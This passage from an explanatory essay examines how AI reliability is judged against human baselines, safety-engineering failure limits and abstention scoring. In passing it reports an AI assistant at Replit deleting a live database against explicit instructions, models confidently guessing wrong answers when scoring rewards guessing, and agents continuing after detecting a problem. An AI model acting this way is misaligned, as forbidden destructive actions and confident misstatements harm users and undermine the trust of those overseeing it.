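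ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks look too short compared with easy ones, and the estimated rate of AI progress could also be wrong. Most of the longest tasks have no human times to correct. In the suite METR introduced in January 2026, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

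### Contractors and maintainers

METR's choice of people to time matters far more than how it treated their failures. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from a METR software project and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, who already knew the code. A maintainer fixed one issue in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes before METR could accept it.

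The three AI models that attempted these issues did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the ratios between contractors' and maintainers' times on these few issues held generally, Opus 4.5's horizon of almost five hours would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's work. Contractors and maintainers are both competent, so "as good as a competent person" fits either figure. The contractors' times are the relevant ones for an employer who would otherwise hire a freelancer, and the maintainers' times are relevant if the team that wrote the code would otherwise do the work.

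The same problem arises outside METR's tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates time horizons on a collection of mathematical programming problems and cautions that these also depend on the choice of human baseline.

### Where the human and AI curves cross

One proposal avoids choosing between 50% and 80% by comparing success rates directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the success curves fitted to METR's experts and to each model, and finds the task length at which they cross. Each is METR's usual logistic curve, written as

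log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

where *t* is in minutes, *α* sets the success rate on one-minute tasks and *β* is the slope, measured per doubling of *t*. The two curves cross at

log₂(*t*) = (*α* of the model − *α* of people) / (*β* of the model − *β* of people)

For METR's experts, *α* is 2.55 and *β* is 0.39. For GPT-5, they are 4.1 and 0.58. The formula gives 1.55/0.19, or about 8.2, and the unrounded figures put the crossing at 269 minutes. GPT-5 therefore did better than the experts on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and worse on longer ones. At the crossing, where GPT-5 performs at "human level", both succeed only about 36% of the time.

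The experts' curve also shows how demanding a fixed threshold can be. Their success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about eight minutes, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5. Under an 80% threshold, METR's experts would therefore count as unable to do ten-minute tasks.

People overtake GPT-5 on long tasks because their success rate falls more slowly with length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that found the same pattern using a Weibull curve, with a shape parameter of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. A lower shape parameter means a slower decline. Zhao proves that a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve, for people as for AI agents, so the curve does not establish that people become more dependable as they get deeper into a job. Differences between people could have the same effect, because a contractor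 without the right expertise will fail at short tasks as well as long ones.

The crossing point becomes absurd when the two curves are nearly parallel, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5's slope, *β*, was about 0.40, almost the same as the experts', which put the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. If the difference between the slopes were twice as large, the crossing would be at the square root of 444 billion, or about 666,000 minutes (15 months).

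The post then uses a stronger human baseline. METR's experts succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks on their fitted curve. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50%, Opus 4.5's crossing point falls by a factor of about 12 billion, to 35.9 minutes, even though the model's own results are unchanged. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The crossing point is too sensitive to be a good headline number, but the comparison behind it is still informative. Opus 4.5's fitted curve gives a success rate of about 33% on 16-hour tasks, which is 11 points above METR's experts and 17 points below the imagined stronger group. The disagreement is therefore about a modest difference in success rates, and more human attempts at long tasks could settle it. The post's author warns against reading much into the 444 billion figure and concludes only that Claude had roughly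 caught up with METR's existing baselines.

The author's forecast of when models will overtake people at every task length is much less sensitive to the choice of baseline, moving only from early to late 2026 under the stronger one. But the author assumes that the crossing point will reach infinity on a particular date, and the evidence for that growth curve depends heavily on which models the analysis includes.

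### The average expert, the best expert and the whole panel

"Human performance" can mean very different scores even when the same people take the same test. Suppose ten equally skilled engineers attempt the same 20 tasks, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task. Their average score will be about 50%. The top scorer will typically solve 13 or 14 tasks, about 67%, through luck. The chance that at least one of the ten solves a given task is 99.9%. A system that succeeds 60% of the time scores above the average engineer, below the top scorer and far below the ten engineers' combined result.

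METR's data show a similar gap. Only 51% of individual attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, but about 80% of those tasks (82 of 103) had at least one success that METR could use.

ARC Prize kept a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the set it released in 2025, only if at least two people had solved it in two tries or fewer. People as a group therefore score 100%, while the average participant solved about 60%. The rule shows that every puzzle is solvable, but no single person had to solve them all. A system that solved 75% would beat the average participant but appear to be 25 points below humans if it were compared with the group score.

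A panel score counts a task as solved if any member solves it, just as pass@k does if any of k attempts succeeds, so a fair comparison gives the system several attempts too. The average engineer is the right reference for deciding whether to assign the next job to an engineer or an agent, if either would get one attempt. The best person's score suits a claim that a system surpasses every expert, but that person should take a second test first, because choosing the top scorer selects for luck as well as skill.

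Human scores can be especially useful where success is a matter of judgement. In one task in METR's November 2026 update, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people. The models' raw scores on this task would mean little without the human results for comparison.

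### Does beating doctors mean that a system can diagnose?

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

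MAI-DxO clearly passes a test of matching generalists on these cases. But a system that got only 40% of the hard cases right would also pass, and few people would say that such a system can diagnose these diseases. Probably few would say that the generalists can either, and they normally refer such patients to specialists.

Matching people's success rate therefore shows that a system can do a task only if those people can do it themselves. The original argument avoids this problem by specifying a *competent* person, but deciding who is competent requires some view of how often they should succeed at the task, so a human reference still needs a success-rate threshold for the person.

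MAI-DxO is right in 83% of these hard cases, so it can diagnose many of them under the study's conditions, whatever doctors score. The comparison with doctors is useful for judging whether a patient who can see only a generalist would do better with the system. On these figures she would, if the simulated results carry over to real patients, who may describe their symptoms badly or leave something out.

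The doctors' working conditions also affect how large the system's lead looks. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, reported an average success rate of 20% for doctors who had to work without search engines or reference books. The rise to 36% may partly reflect different doctors or cases, but doctors who aren't allowed to look things up are poor stand-ins for doctors in a clinic.

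Doctors did 11 points better on the emergency cases than on the journal's, whereas the system did three points worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that beats doctors on the hardest cases will beat them by even more on routine ones.

### How to run a human baseline

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. It recommends that researchers first decide which population the claim concerns, then recruit enough people from it to detect the difference they care about. People and models should face the same test items, with comparable instructions, tools and effort. Researchers should also check the quality of the human data, report the uncertainty in the human and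 model scores, and publish how they recruited, trained and paid the participants.

To follow this advice, METR would need to pay its human baseliners in a way that doesn't reward giving up, match them to tasks they are qualified for, and report their success rates by task length. The MAI-DxO comparison would need to include specialists before anyone claims that the system is better than doctors in general.

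Following the advice for long tasks would be expensive. Twenty attempts at each of METR's 31 longest tasks, at eight hours per attempt, would take 4,960 hours, almost twice the human time in Kwa and colleagues' whole study, and would cost about $600,000 at the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer. Evaluators who can't afford this can still make a narrower claim, for example that a model did better than these contractors, under this payment scheme, on tasks of up to two hours.

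### When matching people may not be enough

Critics of human parity argue that it sets too low a standard for machines, because a single system can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a thousand doctors see ten patients each, and each doctor has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing each patient, independently of the others. They will make about 500 errors among the 10,000 patients. If every patient then sees a second, equally good doctor, both doctors will misdiagnose about 25 of them. An AI system with the same 5% error rate might always fail on one kind of case that makes up 5% of patients. It would also make about 500 errors, but asking it again would correct none of them.

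Real models fall between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a METR task usually all end the same way. Asking a different model may also help less than hoped, since models tend to complete the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete, though some of that arises because long tasks are hard for every model. Doctors' errors aren't independent either, since many doctors learned from the same textbooks.

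The number of errors alone is a poor reason to demand a higher success rate from an AI system than from doctors. If a system is so cheap that people use it ten times as often as they would consult a doctor, it makes ten times as many errors at the same error rate, but it also gives ten times as many correct diagnoses.

The main reply is that waiting for a higher success rate also harms patients. At the rates measured on Microsoft's emergency cases, the system would correctly diagnose about 800 of every 1,000 patients, and the physicians about 470. If those results held in practice, a health service that refused to use the system until it reached 95% would forgo about 330 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients while it waited. Shared errors can also be easier to fix, because a single update can correct one everywhere, whereas a thousand doctors would each have to learn of their mistake. But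 a faulty update can spread just as quickly.

If a doctor and a system have equal success rates, a patient choosing between them has the same chance of a correct diagnosis either way, even if the system makes the same errors with other patients. A health service that replaces all its doctors with one system faces a different risk, because it also loses the second opinions that used to catch mistakes. It should therefore ask for more than an equal average success rate, particularly evidence of how many of the system's errors its remaining staff would catch. The averages for MAI-DxO don't provide that evidence. On the hard cases, the physicians might have been right about all of the 17% that the system got wrong, or about none of them.

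## Setting the required success rate by the cost of failure

A health service could also base the required success rate on the harm a wrong diagnosis does, rather than on how often doctors are right. The greater the harm from a failure relative to the benefit of a success, the more often a system has to succeed before it is worth using.

Suppose a success is worth *V*, an unnoticed failure costs *L*, and nobody would otherwise do the task. An agent with success rate *p* that works unattended then gains, on average,

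*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

per task. This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the break-even threshold is 50%. It is 80% if a failure loses four times as much, and 99% if it loses 99 times as much. Setting the threshold too high rules out agents that would be worth using. When a failure loses four times what a success gains, an agent with a 90% success rate earns half of *V* per task on average, and a manager who requires 99% gives that up.

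The threshold is higher if somebody already does the work. With *V* at $10 and *L* at $40, an agent breaks even at an 80% success rate. But if an employee gains an average of $5 per task, after wages and mistakes, the agent has to average more than $5 to do better, which takes a success rate above 90%. The agent's running costs raise the threshold in the same way.

*L* is an average over all failures, so a rare disaster can dominate it. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $10 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $1,010, and with *V* at $10 the threshold is 99%. A tester who had seen only the $10 failures would have set the threshold at 50%.

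### When checking beats a higher success rate

Now suppose a person checks each result for a cost of *k*, catches every failure and throws it away at no further loss. The average gain becomes *pV* − *k*, so checked use pays when *p* > *k*/*V*. It beats unattended use when the check costs less than the failures it prevents:

*k* < (1 − *p*)*L*

For a task with *V* at $10, *L* at $990 and *k* at $2, the threshold is 99% without checks and 20% with them. An agent that succeeds only 60% of the time earns an average of $4 per task if someone checks its work. Without checks, it would need a success rate of 99.4% to earn as much. Checking is worthwhile until the agent succeeds 99.8% of the time. If a failure cost only $10, checking would stop being worthwhile at 80%.

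These figures depend heavily on the checker. If the checker catches only a share *d* of failures, the average gain is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *k*

If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, the threshold for the $990 task rises from 20% to about 93%, and the agent that succeeds 60% of the time loses almost $36 a task. A company that relies on review to make up for a mediocre agent therefore needs to know what share of failures its reviewers miss, but few companies measure this.

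### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers usually start from the accident rate people will tolerate and work back to the highest failure rate they can allow. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers protective functions such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Suppose the pressure gets too high once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. Then the valve may fail to shut at most one time in 500.

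The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It measures failure as the probability that a function fails when needed if a plant rarely needs it, and as dangerous failures per hour if the function works often or continuously. PR electronics, an equipment maker, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. The table shows the standard's bands, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), and translates them into success rates.

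| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Success rate on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The valve needs SIL 2. The per-demand and per-hour failure rates differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they allow roughly the same number of accidents for a function that the plant needs once a year. For functions needed more often, the number of accidents allowed depends on which rate is used, and a reader who picks the wrong column can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

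### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators grade failures by their effects. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), gives the following scheme. A "failure condition" is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults causes it.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour |
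|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None set |
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 100 at each step from minor to catastrophic. The expected harm per hour is then the same in every class only if a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a passenger's discomfort.

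Unlike the break-even formula, the scheme does not account for the value of a flight. Its top figure is based on the existing safety record of aircraft. According to the FAA, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. The regulators assumed an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one per billion flight hours.

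*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives a second derivation of the one-in-a-billion limit. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each condition must have a rate of roughly one in a billion per flight hour for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. Manufacturers now build thousands of some aircraft types, and for 5,000 aircraft used in the same way, the limit would have to be 50 times lower.

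The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure anyway, because the aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that the figure is not an accident-rate target and that meeting it is not enough for approval. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Copying only the number into a contract for an AI agent would therefore leave out much of what makes aircraft safe.

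### Failures per task, per hour and per year

The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics may count flights, departures or hours, and prefers hours because they measure people's exposure to risk. For an AI agent the choice of unit can change the verdict. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day, around the clock, then

failures per hour = (1 − *p*) × 1,000 / 24

failures per year = (1 − *p*) × 365,000

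| Success rate per task | Failures per day | Failures per hour | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.42 | 3,650 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.042 | 365 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.0042 | 37 |
| 99.9999% | 0.001 | 0.000042 | 0.37 |

Suppose the agent performs 1,000 tasks a day, succeeds at 99.95% of them, and every failure is dangerous. At that volume the per-hour column applies, even though the agent's failure rate per task lies inside the on-demand band for SIL 3. The agent fails about 0.02 times an hour, roughly 2,000 times the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level. To reach SIL 1, it could fail at most once in about 4 million tasks. To match aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition, it could fail at most once in about 42 billion tasks, or once in 114,000 years at this pace.

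"Per hour" is ambiguous because it can refer to hours on the clock, hours the agent runs or hours of human work it replaces. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day with a 99.9% success rate fails about once a day, which is 0.042 failures per hour on the clock. If each task takes the agent three minutes, several copies must run at once, for a total of 50 running hours a day, and the rate is 0.02 failures per running hour. If each task would take a person half an hour, the agent replaces 500 hours of human work a day, and the rate is 0.002 failures per hour of human work. A developer who could choose the unit after seeing the results could report a rate about 20 times lower.

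The FAA closes a similar loophole for risks that arise in only one part of a flight. It wants them counted per flight and divided by one hour, however long the flight is. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing, with a chance of 5 in a billion per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk would be 0.5 in a billion per hour and would pass. Under the FAA's rule, it is 5 in a billion and fails. An agent's risky actions should likewise be assessed separately from the rest of its work. If one task in 100 involves a payment and the agent gets a tenth of payments wrong, these errors lower its overall success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but the decision whether to let it make payments should be based on the 10% error rate.

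The yearly figure matters most for losses that a company can't absorb. Suppose one task in a million fails in a way that bankrupts the company. At 1,000 tasks a day, the chance of bankruptcy within a year is about 31%. The break-even formula gives the same threshold whether the system does one task or 365,000, so it suits losses that average out over many tasks but not a loss that ends the business.

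### Why software has levels but no failure rate

Aircraft software follows a different rule from the rest of the aircraft. The industry standard DO-178C sorts software into levels A to E by the worst failure condition it could contribute to, with A for catastrophic. A higher level requires more work on requirements, reviews, tests and records, an approach engineers call development assurance. By Rushby's count, the previous version, DO-178B, set 28 objectives for level D, 57 for C, 65 for B and 66 for A, and required people outside the development team to handle some of them.

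DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, says that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Secondary accounts often make this unclear. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, for example, prints a failure rate beside each level, but those rates apply to the failure conditions, not the software. Developing software to level A doesn't show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and testing alone couldn't show that either.

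Daniels and Tudor argue that failure rates suit parts that wear out, whereas software fails whenever particular circumstances arise. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Other researchers reply that nobody knows when the fatal circumstances will arise, so a probability is still the right way to describe the risk. The probability is meaningful, but it depends on both the software and its surroundings, so a long record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability if the surroundings are about to change.

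Rushby points out a puzzle in the standard. The allowed failure rate is 100 times lower for a catastrophic condition than for a hazardous one, yet level A has only one more objective than level B, and every objective concerns correctness. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? The answer he favours is that the extra work raises the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If that probability is *P*, and faulty software would fail in a share *f* of uses, then

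chance of *n* uses without failure = *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a program is faultless, and that it would fail once in 1,000 uses if they are wrong. Its average failure rate is one in 100,000. Its chance of getting through a million uses without failing is still 99%, because that is the chance that it is faultless. A program known to fail once in 100,000 uses has the same average rate, but its chance of getting through a million uses without failing is about 1 in 22,000.

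Language-model agents can't benefit from this argument. They are known to make mistakes, so *P* is zero and only the failure rate is left. Software that meets its requirements can also be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error, and that most software errors come from wrong requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, much as its design specified.

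### Certifying machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending development assurance to machine learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) explains that the older method doesn't simply carry over, because requirements may not fully describe how a trained model behaves and the model's performance depends on the data. Developers would have to show how they chose and labelled the data, and that the model keeps working under unusual conditions. EASA writes that AI must not lower safety expectations, but sets no success rate in the paper.

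EASA published its first detailed proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA will address generative AI later, so the proposal does not yet cover an agent built on a language model. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper, open for comment until August, that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "advanced automation", where there may be no human user.

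One principle in the EASA conference paper would transfer easily. The evidence required should grow with the risk and with how far people rely on the system. An AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on unverified output in safety work, the tool has to qualify at a level that matches the risk. This rule applies the break-even argument about checking to regulation, and requiring full and independent verification addresses the problem of the reviewer who misses one failure in ten.

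### Applying the method to general agents

Aviation's method requires a list of what can go wrong. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, misleading information or no prediction at all. There is no such short list for an agent with a web browser, a company's passwords and an instruction to "sort out the supplier problem", and its owner can't assign a rate to a failure that nobody has thought of.

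Losses are also hard to estimate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Depending on the backups, such a deletion might take an afternoon to repair or destroy the business. When *L* is much larger than *V*, the allowed failure rate is close to *V*/*L*, so a tenfold uncertainty in the loss produces a tenfold uncertainty in the allowed rate.

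A third difficulty is that safeguards may fail together, since a second copy of a model is likely to miss the first one's mistakes. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so under that rule a second copy would count for little as a safeguard. By the FAA's standard for pilots, an employee who skims 1,000 results a day would probably not count as one. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on pilots to correct a fault only if the pilots will notice it and have time to act, because it doesn't think anyone can yet quantify crew errors.

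Aviation also had more time to adapt its standards than AI developers have. Rushby attributes part of aviation's record to aircraft being similar to one another and changing in generations 10 or 20 years apart, which lets slow-moving standards keep up. Companies replace their AI models every few months.

These are good reasons not to borrow the numbers, but most of them don't rule out using severity classes, because sorting failures by their effects doesn't require a probability. The FAA describes this step as necessarily qualitative, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of IEC 61508 about choosing a level, includes qualitative methods as well as numerical ones. The loss estimates can also be rough if the classes are broad. If each class covers a hundredfold range of losses, an estimate that is wrong by a factor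 of three will usually still fall in the right class. An agent's owner can also list what it has permission to change, even though nobody can list everything it might do.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 requests a day. The manager can accept one clumsy reply a day, so a 99.9% success rate is enough for avoiding those. She can accept one wrong refund a month, or one in about 30,000 requests. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 requests without a wrong refund, or three months of supervised work, which is slow but possible. She would accept losing the order database once a century at most, and testing that would take 300 years. She should guard against this loss by removing the agent's permission to delete records and keeping a backup it can't reach, rather than by setting a required success rate.

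## Handing back uncertain cases instead of succeeding every time

An agent that gets one refund in five wrong could still be safe to use if it recognised the requests it was likely to get wrong and passed them to an employee. On this argument, a system doesn't have to succeed nearly every time as long as it can predict its own failures. In selective prediction, a system completes the tasks it will probably get right and abstains from the others, by declining them or handing them back. Two numbers describe the result:

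coverage = tasks attempted / all tasks

success rate on attempted tasks = successes / tasks attempted

Here a task counts as attempted only if the system submits a result.

Suppose an agent would succeed at 80 of 100 tasks. It hands back 20 tasks, including 15 of the 20 it would have failed. It succeeds at 75 of the 80 it keeps, so its coverage is 80% and its success rate on attempted tasks is 94%. If it handed back 20 tasks at random, it would avoid only about four failures and its success rate would stay at 80%.

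If a success is worth $10 and an unnoticed failure costs $40, the agent breaks even when it attempts every task. Handing back the 20 tasks makes the agent worth using without making it better at any task, because it then gains $550, or $450 if each returned task takes up $5 of an employee's time.

### Which tasks to hand back

Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters, applies the break-even formula to each task instead of to the average. If a success is worth *V*, a failure costs *L* and handing a task back costs *h*, the system should attempt a task only when its chance of success *p* satisfies

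*p* > (*L* − *h*) / (*V* + *L*)

The figures above give a threshold of 70%. No other rule gives a higher success rate at the same coverage, because every kept task is more likely to succeed than any rejected one.

An agent with a low average success rate can therefore still be useful. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 25% chance on the rest, for an average of 60%. If it attempts 100 tasks, it loses $1,000 on average. If it attempts only the easier half, it gains $375, or $125 after the cost of handing back the other 50. But the rule depends on the true chance of success on each task, which an agent can only estimate.

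### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most AI tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can score higher than "I don't know" but never lower. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but that is enough to make guessing the better strategy on a test scored this way.

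In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that declines a repair gets the same mark as one that submits a broken repair. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k have the same drawback when a benchmark counts every task handed back as a failure.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects to score

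*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A target of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in *Nature*, tested a simple way to make models abstain. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the rates implied by the published scores.

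| Model | Coverage | Success on attempted questions | Coverage with the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% because the model also abstained on questions it would have got right. When the scoring deducted one point for each error, all four models scored higher with the check. A developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard therefore has a reason to leave out the check, even though it would remove two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors.

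The models abstained more when the instructions stated a larger penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

A model can also have a low confidence threshold for answering when nobody specifies one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer did only about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one did good, which is very unlikely for refunds.

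Developers can build a penalty into training instead, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty produces a single confidence threshold. A model trained for trivia questions might guess too often about drug doses. Stating the confidence target in each prompt avoids this, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one.

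### Current scores when errors cost points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises errors. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer cancels out a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test launched in November 2025, and the highest score was 13.

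Scores have since risen a great deal. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46, though Fable had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. The table below gives rough estimates based on the published figures, leaving aside partly correct answers. The last three columns show what the same answers would score under different penalties.

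| Model | Coverage | Success on attempted questions | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63% | 93% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 76% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable is better for someone who can easily check answers, and Carbon is better for someone who will act on them unchecked. The two models score equally when the penalty for an error is about half the credit for a correct answer. Fable might abstain more if its instructions stated a three-point penalty, so its score of 2 applies only to its current behavior.

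The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. But a model that refused every question would score 0%, so the rate needs to be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answered.

A model can score higher without getting better at abstaining. When an earlier Fable took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its gain mainly to higher accuracy. Still, developers now have more reason to care about errors, because AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in the company's headline index (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

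### Calibration and discrimination

How well a system chooses which cases to hand back depends on how well its confidence predicts its results. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a calibrated system succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

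A system's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help it decide which tasks to hand back. Suppose it succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and gives every task 80% confidence. It would attempt every task with a threshold of 75% and hand them all back with a threshold of 85%, so changing the threshold can't raise its success rate on the tasks it attempts.

A badly calibrated system can still separate its successes from its failures. If it gives 99% confidence to every success and 98% to every failure, a threshold of 98.5% removes every failure, and its owner can find that threshold from past results. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for abstention, but calibration helps an owner choose a threshold without first collecting many results.

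The next table shows how well the agent's confidence scores must separate successes from failures to reach the 94% in the opening example. It assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow equally wide bell curves, and that the agent hands back the 20 tasks it is least confident about.

| Discrimination | Failures among the 20 handed back | Success rate on the 80 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 80% |
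| 0.54 | 5 | 81% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 86% |
| 0.94 | 15 | 94% |
| 1.00 | 20 | 100% |

None of the 15 agents on Princeton's online tracker comes close to a discrimination of 0.94, and the highest is 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time but has a discrimination of only 0.54, so handing back the fifth of cases it is least confident about would hardly help.

Rabanser and colleagues, who run the tracker, found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, whose general-assistant tasks involve web browsing and files. Some of the newest models did worse on GAIA than older ones. The researchers asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished, which leaves time to stop a refund the agent has only drafted, but not one it has already sent.

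There may be better ways to identify uncertain answers than asking a model how confident it is. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the average log-probability of the words in an answer, which measures how likely the model was to produce them. This separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a small model. But the questions were factual, and a long agent task can fail because of one bad step among hundreds of likely words.

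### Whether agents act on a warning

An agent that detects a problem may still carry on. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based on factory quality control. An agent analyses measurements in several stages, and each stage is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, if the gauge is too imprecise, later statistics based on its measurements are meaningless.

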